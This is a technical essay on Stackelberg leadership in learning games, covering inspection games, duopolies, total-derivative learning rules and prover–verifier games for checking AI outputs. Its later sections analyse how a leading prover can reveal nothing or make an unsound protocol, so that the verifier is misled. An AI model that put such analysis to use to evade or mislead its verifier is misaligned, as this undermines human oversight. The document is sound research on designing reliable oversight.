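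With or without leadership, the inspector uses its inspection in the first period with probability 1/3. In simultaneous play, the inspected party violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector leads, the inspected party complies in the first period and violates in the second only if the inspection has already been used, so the expected loss falls to 1/3. Some loss remains because the inspected party can see when the inspections have run out. In von Stengel's general model, the inspected party also complies while inspections remain and then violates as often as it can.

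### What the follower has to know and believe

So far the follower has known the checking rate exactly. If it does not, committing in the single-period inspection game beats the Nash equilibrium for the inspector exactly when it brings the violation rate below 1/7. At a violation rate of 1/7, checking and not checking are equally good for the inspector, who gets −10/7 at every checking rate. Fewer violations are better for the inspector whatever the checking rate.

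Suppose the inspector commits to p = 0.25, but the other side believes p is 0.15 and violates because it expects to gain 0.5. Its true expected payoff is −0.5, and the inspector gets −8.5, about six times its Nash loss. Both would have done better if the other side had estimated p correctly. If the other side overestimates p, the inspector is not harmed, because the other side still complies.

Underestimates are likely if the follower has to infer the rate from experience. Suppose it watches 20 periods and then violates if it has seen fewer than four checks. At a true rate of 0.25, this happens about 23% of the time, which is more than 1/7. The inspector's average payoff is then −2.1, worse than if it had not committed. A higher rate makes this mistake less likely. The best choice here is about 0.45, where the follower misjudges the rate only about 0.5% of the time and the inspector gets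 about −0.48. That is still much better than the Nash equilibrium, but it takes more than twice as many checks.

Even a follower that knows the announced rate may not believe it. Against a party that complies, the inspector saves 1 whenever it skips a check, so it would like to announce 0.21 and never check. If the other side anticipates this, the announcement is worthless and the players are back at the Nash equilibrium. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector use a "roulette wheel" or another random device with verifiable probabilities. (Learning slowly is not a substitute, since the inspector's own gradient still pushes p down while the other side complies.)

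A leader with partial commitment can do worse than one with none. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* considers leaders who can commit only to a set of actions. If the available sets divide the leader's options into separate intervals, the leader's payoff lies between those from simultaneous play and full commitment. With other collections of sets, that payoff can fall below the leader's worst payoff in simultaneous play.

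The leader also has to know the follower's payoffs to predict its response. If the inspected party gains 4 from an undetected violation instead of 2, it complies only when p is above 1/3. An inspector who commits to p = 0.21 then gets about −8.7.

Even a follower with the right payoffs and beliefs may respond too slowly. If the inspected party learns by gradient steps, its violation probability q changes in proportion to 2 − 10p, which is −0.1 at a checking rate of p = 0.21 and −2.5 at p = 0.45. At the same learning rate, a party that starts out always violating therefore takes 25 times as long to reach full compliance at the lower checking rate. The inspector is worse off than in the Nash equilibrium until the violation rate falls below 1/7.

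## Why a slow learner is not automatically a leader

In a zero-sum game, a slow learner can end up as the leader even though its updates ignore how the follower will respond. This is because, when the follower is best responding, the leader's gradient with the follower held fixed equals the gradient that accounts for the follower's response. In most general-sum games the two gradients differ, so learning slowly does not by itself give a player the benefits of committing first.

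### Two gradients that usually differ

Let f₁ and f₂ be the costs of the leader and the follower, and let φ₁(x) = f₁(x, r(x)) be the leader's cost when the follower plays its best response r(x). The slope of φ₁ is the total derivative, ∂f₁/∂x + (∂f₁/∂y) r′(x). A player that follows its ordinary gradient uses only the first term.

In a zero-sum game, ∂f₁/∂y is zero when the follower is at its optimum, so a slow leader using its ordinary gradient descends φ₁ without computing r′. The same is true when both players have the same cost. In other games, the second term of φ₁′, (∂f₁/∂y)r′, is usually nonzero.

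The prover–verifier game of Anil and colleagues lies in between. If the same parameters control the prover's behavior both when "yes" is correct and when "no" is correct, its optimum is a trade-off between the two cases, and a small change from there can still raise or lower the verifier's loss.

A larger ratio τ does not make the slow learner a leader, because it cannot move the critical points of ordinary gradient play. These points always satisfy the first-order conditions for a Nash equilibrium, ∂f₁/∂x = 0 and ∂f₂/∂y = 0.

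Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2023) state in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* that differential Nash and differential Stackelberg equilibria are equivalent in fully cooperative games. Under their definitions, every differential Stackelberg equilibrium is a differential Nash equilibrium, but the converse is false. Suppose both players receive the payoff 3xy − x² − y². Neither can gain by moving alone from the origin, so it is a differential Nash equilibrium. But if the leader moves to x, the follower's best response is y = 3x/2 and both receive 5x²/4, so the origin is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. The equivalence does hold for stable Nash equilibria, but gradient ascent moves away from this one at every ratio of learning rates.

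### A duopoly

Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs, and production costs nothing. Firm 1 earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂) and firm 2 earns q₂(1 − q₁ − q₂). Their ordinary gradients are

```
firm 1:   1 − 2q₁ − q₂
firm 2:   1 − q₁ − 2q₂
```

Both gradients are zero only at the Nash equilibrium (1/3, 1/3), where each firm earns 1/9. The trace of J is −(2 + 2τ) and its determinant is 3τ, so the equilibrium is stable at every ratio τ. Since the gradients are linear, the smooth training path converges to it from any starting point.

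Now let firm 2 learn a thousand times as fast as firm 1. Its output is then always close to its best response, r(q₁) = (1 − q₁)/2, and substituting this into firm 1's ordinary gradient gives (1 − 3q₁)/2. Firm 1 still stops at 1/3 because its gradient is calculated with firm 2's output held fixed, even though firm 2 has already responded to firm 1's current output.

Firm 1's profit changes with q₂ at the rate −q₁, and r′ is −1/2, so the total derivative contains an extra q₁/2. Along the response curve it equals 1/2 − q₁, which is zero at q₁ = 1/2. Firm 2 responds with q₂ = 1/4.

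| Firm 1 follows | Outputs | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its ordinary gradient | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Its total derivative | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Firm 1 gains by producing more because firm 2 then produces less. At the Stackelberg point, firm 1's ordinary gradient is −1/4, so if it followed that gradient it would cut its output toward 1/3, however slowly it learned.

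With the total derivative, the Stackelberg point is also stable at every ratio (the trace of J is −(3/2 + 2τ) and the determinant is 2τ). So in this game the choice of gradient, not the ratio, determines where training settles.

It also matters that only one firm leads. If both follow their total derivatives, each expecting the other to cut its output in response, they settle at outputs of 2/5 and earn 0.08 each, less than in the Nash equilibrium.

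Fiez and colleagues simulated a duopoly with a price of 100 minus total output and unit costs of 5 and 2. Firm 1, the leader, produced 30.67 units when it used the ordinary gradient and 46 when it used the total derivative. The firms had equal learning rates in the first run, but firm 1 learned more slowly than firm 2 in the second, so the simulation alone does not show which change raised its output. But J for ordinary gradient play is the same as in the game above, so firm 1 would still have ended at 30.67 units if it had learned more slowly with the ordinary gradient.

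### A stable point that is not an equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, a large enough ratio makes every non-degenerate critical point unstable unless it is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. With ordinary gradients, this can fail in a general-sum game. Suppose the players minimise

```
f₁  =  −x²/2 + 2xy − 2y²
f₂  =  (y − x)²/2
```

The follower's best response is y = x. The leader's velocity is x − 2y, which equals −x once the follower reaches y = x, so the players converge to the origin. The trace of J is 1 − τ and its determinant is τ, so the origin is stable for every ratio τ above 1.

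The leader's cost along the response curve is −x²/2, which is highest at the origin, so the origin is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium either, because the leader's cost is also −x²/2 when the follower's strategy y is fixed at zero. If the follower is fast, each small step the leader takes toward the origin lowers its cost against the follower's current strategy, but leaves that cost higher than before the step once the follower has responded. Making the follower even faster doesn't make the origin unstable.

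### The Stackelberg learning rule

To use the total derivative, the leader needs r′. As in the zero-sum case, it comes from differentiating the follower's condition, ∂f₂/∂y = 0, along the response curve:

```
∂²f₂/∂y∂x  +  (∂²f₂/∂y²) r′  =  0
r′  =  −(∂²f₂/∂y²)⁻¹ ∂²f₂/∂y∂x
```

The implicit function theorem guarantees that r exists and is differentiable near a point where ∂f₂/∂y is zero and the follower's Hessian, ∂²f₂/∂y², is invertible. The formula uses only derivatives at the current (x, y), so the leader can use it before the follower has reached its best response.

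Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, build their learning rule on it:

```
x  ←  x − γ₁ [ ∂f₁/∂x − (∂²f₂/∂y∂x)ᵀ (∂²f₂/∂y²)⁻¹ ∂f₁/∂y ]
y  ←  y − γ₂ ∂f₂/∂y
```

The leader's learning rate γ₁ is smaller than the follower's γ₂. Only the leader's update differs from ordinary gradient play.

The rule also helps in zero-sum games. The extra term is zero once the follower is at its optimum, but not while the follower is still catching up. In Example A, f = −x² + 3xy − y²/2, the leader's ordinary gradient is −2x + 3y, and the extra term is three times the follower's gradient, or 9x − 3y. They sum to 7x, so the leader descends φ(x) = 7x²/2 wherever the follower is. The eigenvalues are −7 and −τ, so the origin is stable at every ratio and the players no longer spiral. Ordinary gradients require τ above 2 for stability.

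Fiez and colleagues prove that the same cancellation happens at the critical points of every zero-sum game. To first order, the leader's update at these points does not depend on the follower's error, so all the eigenvalues are real, and the stable points are exactly the differential Stackelberg equilibria.

In general-sum games the cancellation is incomplete, and at a fixed ratio the rule can cycle or have stable points that are not Stackelberg equilibria. With one parameter per player, the follower is at a local worst point of its own objective at any such stable point. As the ratio τ grows, the eigenvalues separate into a slow group, set by the curvature of φ₁, and a fast group, set by the follower's curvature, as in zero-sum games. Every non-degenerate critical point that is not a differential Stackelberg equilibrium therefore becomes unstable at a large enough ratio, so a slow learner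 that follows the total derivative does become a leader, at least locally.

For exact gradients, the 2020 paper gives a local convergence rate to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, under a condition on the matrix of derivatives at that equilibrium. For noisy gradients, it proves that players who start close enough to such an equilibrium converge to it with probability 1 if the ratio of their learning rates grows without bound, both rates shrink as in Borkar's conditions, and the equilibrium attracts both the follower and a leader that descends φ₁.

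### Experiments with the rule

The larger experiments use generative adversarial networks with the generator as leader. In one, a linear generator had to learn a covariance matrix against a quadratic discriminator. Ordinary training cycled, while the Stackelberg rule converged in fewer updates. In another, small networks learned a mixture of eight Gaussian distributions arranged in a circle. Ordinary training cycled and produced poor samples for much of the run, while the Stackelberg rule quickly came close to the true distribution. Fiez and colleagues report that this was consistent across 10 random seeds. With four Gaussians in a diamond, both methods worked.

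These games are zero-sum or nearly so, so they test how well the rule damps rotation, not whether the leader gains from a different equilibrium, as firm 1 does in the duopoly. In the 2019 version of the Gaussian experiments, Fiez and colleagues also let the leader's learning rate decay faster than the follower's under the Stackelberg rule, but gave both players the same decay under ordinary training, so some of the improvement could come from the slower leader.

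Leading does lower a player's cost in a general-sum game from the 2019 paper. Two players choose angles, and each wants to be close to the same target angle but far from the other player. The leader's cost falls from −0.77 in the Nash equilibria to −0.81 in the Stackelberg equilibria, while the follower's rises from −1.30 to −1.05.

### Cheaper ways to estimate the response

For a follower with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, and inverting it directly is out of the question. The leader does not need the inverse itself, however. It needs only the vector w that solves

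```
(∂²f₂/∂y²) w  =  ∂f₁/∂y
```

The conjugate gradient method approximates w using Hessian-vector products, which software can compute without building the Hessian. Fiez and colleagues found that five iterations were enough in their image and Gaussian experiments when each solve started from the previous solution. Some solvers can fail to converge when the follower's objective is much flatter in some directions than in others.

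If the Hessian is singular, there may be no solution. Fiez and colleagues therefore add a constant η to its diagonal, which keeps w from becoming huge in flat directions but makes the leader underestimate the follower's response. In their 2019 experiment on handwritten digits, η was 5,000. The networks produced realistic digits, which shows the computation is feasible with millions of parameters. But in every direction where the follower's curvature was well below 5,000, the correction to the leader's gradient was much smaller than the exact formula would give.

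Another substitute is unrolling, in which the leader simulates a few gradient steps by the follower and differentiates its own cost through them. With more steps, the estimated response approaches r′, but the computation takes longer and usually needs more memory.

Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses roughly one such step. In the form that Fiez and colleagues analyse, it replaces the inverse Hessian in the leader's update with the follower's learning rate γ₂. They note that LOLA can settle at points that are neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria.

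The duopoly shows how much these approximations change the result. Suppose firm 1 expects firm 2 to cut its output by s for each extra unit that firm 1 produces. When firm 2 is at its true best response, firm 1 then stops at q₁ = 1/(3 − 2s). For a follower learning rate of 0.1, the methods give:

| Firm 1's estimate of the response | s | Firm 1's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary gradient) | 0 | 0.333 |
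| LOLA, or one unrolled step | 0.1 | 0.357 |
| Five unrolled steps | 0.336 | 0.430 |
| Ten unrolled steps | 0.446 | 0.475 |
| Inverse Hessian with η = 1 | 0.333 | 0.429 |
| Exact inverse Hessian | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the leader underestimates r′, it ends up between the Nash and Stackelberg points. In a zero-sum game, the same errors would not move the critical points, because the extra term is zero at the follower's optimum whatever value of r′ the leader uses. This holds as long as the follower's gradient is zero only at its optimum. The errors matter more in general-sum games, where the leader also most needs the term.

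LOLA is an exception to the rule that learning rates don't move critical points, because the follower's learning rate appears in the leader's gradient. In the duopoly, raising γ₂ from 0.1 to 0.5 would move firm 1 all the way to the Stackelberg output.

*Learning to Re-Draft* (Moor, Tomasi and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model, which generates sequences by learning to undo random corruption. The corruption process is the leader and the denoiser is the follower. If both simply minimised the denoising loss, the leader could lower it by choosing corruptions that the denoiser already handles well. The leader is therefore rewarded for how much the denoiser improves after one simulated gradient step, measured partly on a fixed reference corruption. The model generated valid molecules substantially more often than models with uniform or masked corruption. However, a corruption that helps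 the denoiser only after many updates may earn little reward, because the simulation covers only one step.

### Keeping only the direct term

*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) omits the response term. The paper divides a reinforcement-learning agent into two players. The leader is a network that estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the follower is an encoder that turns raw observations into features for the leader. Both objectives use the Bellman error, the gap between the agent's estimate and a target based on the reward it received and its estimate for the next state. The leader minimises the mean squared error, while in the version that performed best the follower minimises the variance of the errors within a batch.

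The two objectives differ, so the game is general-sum. Martinez and colleagues write out the leader's full gradient, including the effect of the encoder's response, then drop that effect because it takes a lot of computation. The leader's update treats the encoder's current parameters as constants, and the encoder has the higher learning rate. Martinez and colleagues argue that this timescale separation approximates the Stackelberg equilibrium, and claim that the method converges to a first-order stationary point of the game.

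Making the encoder learn faster does not restore the missing term. As in the duopoly, the updates can stop only where each player's ordinary gradient is zero, and at these points the leader generally has not made the best use of the follower's response.

The omission may matter less in this game than in the duopoly. The mean squared error equals the variance plus the square of the mean error. Once the encoder has minimised the variance, a small change in the encoder can affect the leader's loss, to first order, only through the mean error. If the leader's network can shift all its estimates by a constant, and both players use the same data and fixed targets, the leader's own gradient is zero only when the mean error is zero. The missing term is then zero at the critical points, but leaving it out can still change the path of training and which critical points are stable.

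Martinez and colleagues report that the method learns from fewer samples and reaches better final performance than several standard agents. Those gains could come from the separate objectives or the separate learning rates, so they are not evidence that training found a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### When updating slowly does make a leader

The slower side does lead in strategic classification, where people adapt to the decision rules applied to them, such as spam filters and lending rules. Earlier work assumed that the decision-maker leads and the people affected respond at once. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues instead let both sides learn over time and let the decision-maker choose how often to update. Spammers have time to adapt to a filter that stays in place for months, but a filter retrained every few hours adapts to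 spammers who change their emails once a week.

Zrnic and colleagues prove, under assumptions about both sides' learning, that the slower side becomes the leader. This seems to contradict the duopoly, where firm 1 gained nothing from being slow. The difference is in how the slow player estimates its gradient. A slow decision-maker with d parameters θ does the following in each round:

```
deploy    θ + δu, where u is a random direction of length 1
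wait      while the subjects adapt to the deployed rule
update    θ  ←  θ − η (d/δ) · (observed loss) · u
```

The decision-maker tries a slightly changed rule, waits for the other side to adapt, and then measures its loss, without ever differentiating it. On average, its update follows the total derivative, which is the slope of the (slightly smoothed) loss after the other side has adapted.

In the duopoly, waiting before measuring can reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose firm 1 produces 0.4 and firm 2 produces its best response, 0.3. Firm 1 tries 0.41 and 0.39:

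| Firm 1's output | Profit before firm 2 responds | Profit after firm 2 responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.39 | 0.1209 | 0.11895 |
| 0.41 | 0.1189 | 0.12095 |
| Estimated slope | −0.1 | +0.1 |

If firm 1 changes its output and immediately measures the effect, it concludes that it should produce less and moves toward the Nash equilibrium, whereas if it first waits for its rival to respond, it concludes that it should produce more and moves toward the Stackelberg equilibrium. Waiting and then taking an ordinary gradient would not lead it to the Stackelberg equilibrium, because that gradient still holds the rival's new output fixed.

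When the decision-maker is the faster side, Zrnic and colleagues assume that the subjects' average loss, measured after the decision-maker has reacted, approaches the loss from their best fixed action. They don't specify how the subjects achieve this. Subjects who meet this condition already take the reaction into account, so the theorem does not apply to slow subjects who follow their ordinary gradients. In the simulations, whichever side is slower uses the perturbation method above, and the faster side uses ordinary gradient descent.

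One of the paper's examples shows that this assumption is essential. A decision-maker fits a linear regression, and the subjects can shift their features by up to B to raise their predicted outcomes. With one feature and a true coefficient of 1, a shift of μ makes the best-fitting coefficient 1/(1 + μ²), so the subjects' average gain is μ/(1 + μ²). If B is 2 and the subjects lead, they choose μ = 1 and gain 0.5, because a larger shift would lower the coefficient enough to reduce their gain. But the subjects' ordinary gradient is the current coefficient, which is always positive. Subjects who followed it, however slowly, would increase μ to its limit of 2, where they gain only 0.4.

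The decision-maker also does better when the subjects lead. Excluding unavoidable noise, its loss is then 0.25, compared with 0.4 when it leads. For B up to 1, the order of play makes no difference.

The perturbation method is slow because each measurement gives a noisy estimate of the slope. In the duopoly, with δ = 0.01, a single measured profit of about 0.12 produces an estimate of about +12 or −12, although the true slope is 0.1. Firm 1 would have to average more than 10,000 rounds to bring the random error down to the size of the slope. For a convex problem, Zrnic and colleagues give a bound on the decision-maker's average excess loss that shrinks like 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. Their simulations of a one-parameter logistic regression ran for 50,000 rounds with 200 fast updates in each, or ten million in total.

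In their setting, the waiting time does not have to keep growing. A fixed number of updates per round is enough if the subjects run gradient descent on losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and start each round where they ended the last one. For a condition number of 100 and a learning rate near the upper limit, their formula gives about 460 updates per round.

Loftin and colleagues apply the same idea to general-sum games between learners that know only their own payoffs. The leader commits to a slightly perturbed strategy, holds it while the follower adapts, and then updates using its own payoff. The method provably converges to differential Stackelberg equilibria under the same conditions as methods that use the follower's derivatives, provided the follower adapts quickly enough. The leader divides its measured payoff by the size of the perturbation, which also magnifies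 any error from the follower's incomplete adaptation, so as the perturbations shrink, the follower has to get closer to its best response before each measurement.

Loftin and colleagues also propose a way for two identical learners to negotiate during training over which will lead. Without such an arrangement, both may compete to lead. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides prefer to lead and can choose when to update, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other, which might prevent any interaction at all.

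## The argument that the verifier should commit first

If two learners may compete to lead, the game's designer has to decide which one should. Anil and colleagues argue that the verifier should lead in prover–verifier games. They compare every order in which the two players can choose their strategies and see the problem. The equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols only if the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem.

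### Where the players agree and where they conflict

Let x be a claim and f(x) its correct label, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The prover sends a message m, and v is the probability that the verifier then gives to "yes". The two players' losses are then:

```
                 verifier's loss      prover's loss
claim true       −log v               −log v
claim false      −log(1 − v)          −log v
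```

The players' interests align on true claims and conflict on false ones, so the game is general-sum. It would not be zero-sum even if every claim were false, because lowering v from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the verifier's loss by 0.59 and raises the prover's by 1.61.

The prover's loss does not reward honesty, so if the prover learns to send good proofs, it does so because the verifier accepts nothing else.

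The verifier picks a rule, or a random mixture of rules, from a limited set. The limit matters because a verifier that could work out f(x) alone would not need a prover. Anil and colleagues assume that the set contains at least one deterministic rule, v*, that is complete and sound. It also contains the rule that always answers "yes" and the rule that always answers "no".

### Eight orders of play

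Choosing a strategy here means fixing a network's weights, and with them a response to every possible claim or message. The players can choose at the same time, or either can go first. They can learn the problem instance (a claim and its label) before, after or, if they take turns, between their choices. That makes eight games. The relevant equilibrium is Nash when the players choose together, and otherwise Stackelberg with the first mover as leader. Anil and colleagues reach these verdicts:

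| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier, prover, instance | yes | yes | nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both together, instance | yes | no | the verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, instance | no | no | the prover's messages carry no information |
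| Prover, instance, verifier | no | no | the verifier already knows the answer |
| Instance, both together | no | no | the verifier already knows the answer |
| Instance, verifier, prover | no | no | the verifier already knows the answer |
| Instance, prover, verifier | no | no | the verifier already knows the answer |

In the last four games, the verifier chooses its weights after learning the instance. It can then pick a constant rule that ignores the message and always outputs the right label for that instance. This gives the verifier zero loss, but the rule is useless for any other instance. A verifier trained on a small, fixed set of problems could fail in a similar way by memorising their answers.

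(The "no" in the middle column looks wrong for these four games. A complete and sound protocol still gives the verifier zero loss on every instance and leaves the prover nothing to gain, so it is an equilibrium there too. The trouble is that so are many useless rules.)

### A prover that leads

Now suppose that the prover commits to a policy, and the verifier responds before either has seen the instance. To keep the algebra short, let the verifier see only the message. Its best response is to report μ(m), the true probability that a claim is correct given that the prover sent m. Averaged over all messages, μ(m) must equal π, the overall share of true claims. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

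```
average of −log μ(m)   ≥   −log( average of μ(m) )   =   −log π
```

The left side is the prover's loss. It is lowest only when every message leaves the verifier with the same probability π, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If half of all claims are true, the prover's average loss is 2.31 when its messages are informative enough to move the verifier's probability to 0.99 or 0.01, compared with 0.69 when they are uninformative. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

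Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove the general result in *Bayesian Persuasion*, which studies a sender who commits in advance to how much a receiver will learn. Disclosing nothing is optimal whenever the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, as it is when the payoff is logarithmic in that belief.

With other payoffs, a leading sender may reveal something. In the main example of "Bayesian Persuasion", 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who commits to a fully revealing investigation gets convictions in 30% of cases. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this but still convicts everyone incriminated, 60% of all defendants, because an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Seen as a proof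 protocol, this is complete but unsound, since half of the people convicted are innocent. So the prover's total silence is due to the logarithmic loss, but a leading prover can make a protocol unsound under other payoffs too.

A prover can still be the right leader in some games. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover leads and an estimator follows. A prover that always answers correctly wins against every estimator in that game, so it can safely commit. The proof constructs a suitable estimator only after the prover's strategy is fixed. The choice of leader has to suit the game's rules and payoffs, which differ here from those of Anil and colleagues.

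### Players that choose together

If the players choose simultaneously and learn the instance afterwards, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a total failure to communicate. Suppose the prover sends the same message for every claim, and the verifier makes its best guess without looking at the message. Switching to v* could hurt the verifier, because v* may reject the prover's message. The prover has no reason to start sending proofs, because the verifier would ignore them. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem, since neither player can establish a protocol alone.

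### Why a verifier that leads avoids these failures

The verifier commits to a rule v before it receives the instance. The prover then replies to each claim x with the message m that maximizes v(x, m). If every claim has positive probability, the equilibria are the complete and sound protocols. The proof has four steps.

1. **A complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium.** The verifier accepts every true claim and rejects every false one, so its loss is zero and no other commitment can do better. The prover already gets a certain "yes" on true claims. On false claims, no message gives it any chance of one. Its policy is therefore a best response.
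2. **The verifier can always secure a loss of zero.** If it commits to v*, the prover's best response to a true claim is a proof that v* accepts, and no response to a false claim succeeds.
3. **Every equilibrium is complete.** The verifier's loss must be zero, or it would have committed to v* instead. So it gives probability 1 to "yes" on every true claim, given the message that the prover actually sends.
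4. **Every equilibrium is sound.** Suppose some message m had a positive chance of getting a false claim accepted. Since the verifier's loss is zero, the message that the prover actually sends for that claim has no chance. The prover would do better to send m, so it was not playing a best response.

Step 2 depends on the order of play. If the verifier commits first, it evaluates v* against the messages the prover would send in response, whereas in simultaneous play it must evaluate v* against the messages the prover is sending now.

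The logarithmic loss leaves a gap in this argument when the prover must fix its whole policy before learning the instance. Against a sound verifier, the prover's loss on false claims is infinite whatever it sends. Its expected loss is then infinite under every policy, so every policy is a best response, including one that sends nonsense for true claims and one that leaves a loophole in the verifier's rule unused. The gap closes if the prover learns the instance before choosing, if it breaks ties claim by claim, or if its loss has a finite maximum and it can change its message for one claim without changing the others.

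In their proof, Anil and colleagues consider the deterministic rules in the verifier's mixture one at a time. Applying the argument to the mixture as a whole, as above, is safer because a mixture of complete rules may not itself be complete. For example, if two complete rules require proofs in different formats, an even mixture of them accepts any given proof only half the time.

Hammond and Adam-Day point out that assuming v* is deterministic and never accepts a false claim restricts the protocol to problems in NP, the class in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The equivalence fails once they allow verifiers that randomise and sometimes make mistakes.

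### Leadership selects among Nash equilibria

At a complete and sound protocol, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, so every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Committing first rules out the bad Nash equilibria, whereas in the inspection game it gave the inspector a better outcome than any Nash equilibrium.

In the duopoly, a firm that followed its ordinary gradient could not rest at the Stackelberg point, because that gradient left out its rival's response. In the prover–verifier game, the omitted response term vanishes at a complete and sound protocol. The verifier's loss is zero there and never negative, so a small change by either player has no first-order effect on it. A verifier that follows its ordinary gradient can therefore rest at the right solution, but it can also rest at a point where it ignores the prover.

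Anil and colleagues rely on the corollary when they train. They search for a Nash equilibrium because gradients that account for the opponent's response take a lot of computation. They then check whether it is also a verifier-first equilibrium by freezing the verifier and trying to fool it.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, use an older economic model with the same structure. A speaker who knows the facts always wants the listener to say yes, and the listener fixes a rule for what counts as persuasive before the speaker chooses what to show. They use the model to ask what a listener should do when the speaker can present only part of the evidence.

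In one of their examples there are five independent facts, each equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener wants to say yes if at least three support the speaker, but the speaker has time to show only two. No rule can be both complete and sound. If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, it errs in 10 of the 32 cases. If it accepts only two neighbouring facts, such as the second and third, it errs in 5. It errs in only 4 if it divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requires both supporting facts to come from the same group. Every justified request then succeeds, because any three supporting facts must include two from one group.

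Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the listener never needs to randomise, and that every optimal rule is still optimal after the speaker has spoken, so the listener has no reason to abandon it. The inspector, by contrast, would have preferred to stop checking once the other side complied.

### The erasure channel by hand

The equilibrium theorems do not show whether gradient training reaches a good protocol. Anil and colleagues study that question in a game called the binary erasure channel. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prover wants the verifier to answer 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can send message 0 only when the input is 0 and message 1 only when the input is 1, but it can send any other message for either input.

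The prover can send one of three messages. Message 1 is a proof that it cannot forge, message 0 is a confession, and message 2 is a blank. The prover sends the proof with probability a when the input is 1, and confesses with probability b when the input is 0. Otherwise it sends the blank.

Anil and colleagues smooth the verifier's loss to keep its answers away from 0 and 1. With a smoothing strength of 1/8, the verifier's best response to a message is 0.1 + 0.8μ, where μ is the probability that the input is 1 given that message. At a = b = 1/2, its answers are q₁ = 0.9 to the proof, q₂ = 0.5 to the blank and q₀ = 0.1 to the confession. The prover's loss, added over the two inputs, is

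```
L  =  −a log q₁  −  b log q₀  −  (2 − a − b) log q₂
```

If the prover follows its ordinary gradient, it treats the verifier's answers as fixed:

```
∂L/∂a  =  log q₂ − log q₁  =  −0.59
∂L/∂b  =  log q₂ − log q₀  =   1.61
```

Descending this gradient raises a and lowers b, so the prover sends more proofs when it can and confesses less when it can't. As a result, blanks come increasingly from input 0, and q₂ falls. Once a reaches 1, a blank is as strong evidence of input 0 as a confession, so q₂ = q₀ = 0.1 and b stops changing. The verifier then answers "yes" only to the proof.

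A prover that leads also takes into account that q₂ depends on a and b. Sending more proofs makes the blank look more suspicious, which adds 0.8 to the derivative in a. Confessing more makes the blank look more innocent, which subtracts 0.8 from the derivative in b:

| | Ordinary gradient | Including the verifier's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivative in a | −0.59 | +0.21 |
| Derivative in b | +1.61 | +0.81 |

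The derivative with respect to a has changed sign. The leading prover now lowers both a and b until it sends only blanks, and the verifier answers 0.5 every time.

The prover's average loss per input starts at 0.95. It falls to 0.69 if the prover leads, but rises to 1.20 if the prover uses its ordinary gradient. Each ordinary gradient step lowers the prover's loss against the verifier's current answers, but the verifier's response then raises it by more.

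A fourth message makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose there are two blanks, 2 and 3, and the prover starts with these probabilities:

| Message | Input 1 | Input 0 | Verifier's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (proof) | 0.2 | not allowed | 0.9 |
| 2 (blank) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 (blank) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0 (confession) | not allowed | 0.2 | 0.1 |

When the input is 0, the prover shifts towards message 2, the most credible message it can send, which makes that message less credible. When the input is 1, the prover shifts towards the proof. The proof is the only message that stays credible, because it is the only one the prover can't send when the input is 0.

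### What the two convergence theorems assume

Anil and colleagues prove both outcomes for any number of blanks, starting from any policy that gives every allowed message a positive probability. If the two play simultaneously with "reasonable" learning rates, the prover ends up always sending the proof when the input is 1, and the verifier gives a high probability to "yes" only when it receives the proof (Theorem 4). If the prover plays first, it ends up sending only blanks, whatever the learning rates (Theorem 5).

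The proofs in the appendix show that "simultaneous" and "first" differ in the gradient the prover follows, not in which player learns faster. Both proofs use the verifier's best response. In the proof of Theorem 4, the prover's learning rate is much smaller than the verifier's, so the verifier settles before the prover has moved far, and the prover then follows its ordinary gradient. The proof of Theorem 5 substitutes the verifier's best response into the prover's loss before differentiating, so it doesn't involve the verifier's learning rate.

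In Theorem 4 the prover is the slow learner, so the ratio τ is close to zero when the verifier is the intended leader. In a zero-sum game, this would favour the prover as leader. Here the slow prover does not get the leader's outcome, for the same reason that the slow firm in the duopoly did not.

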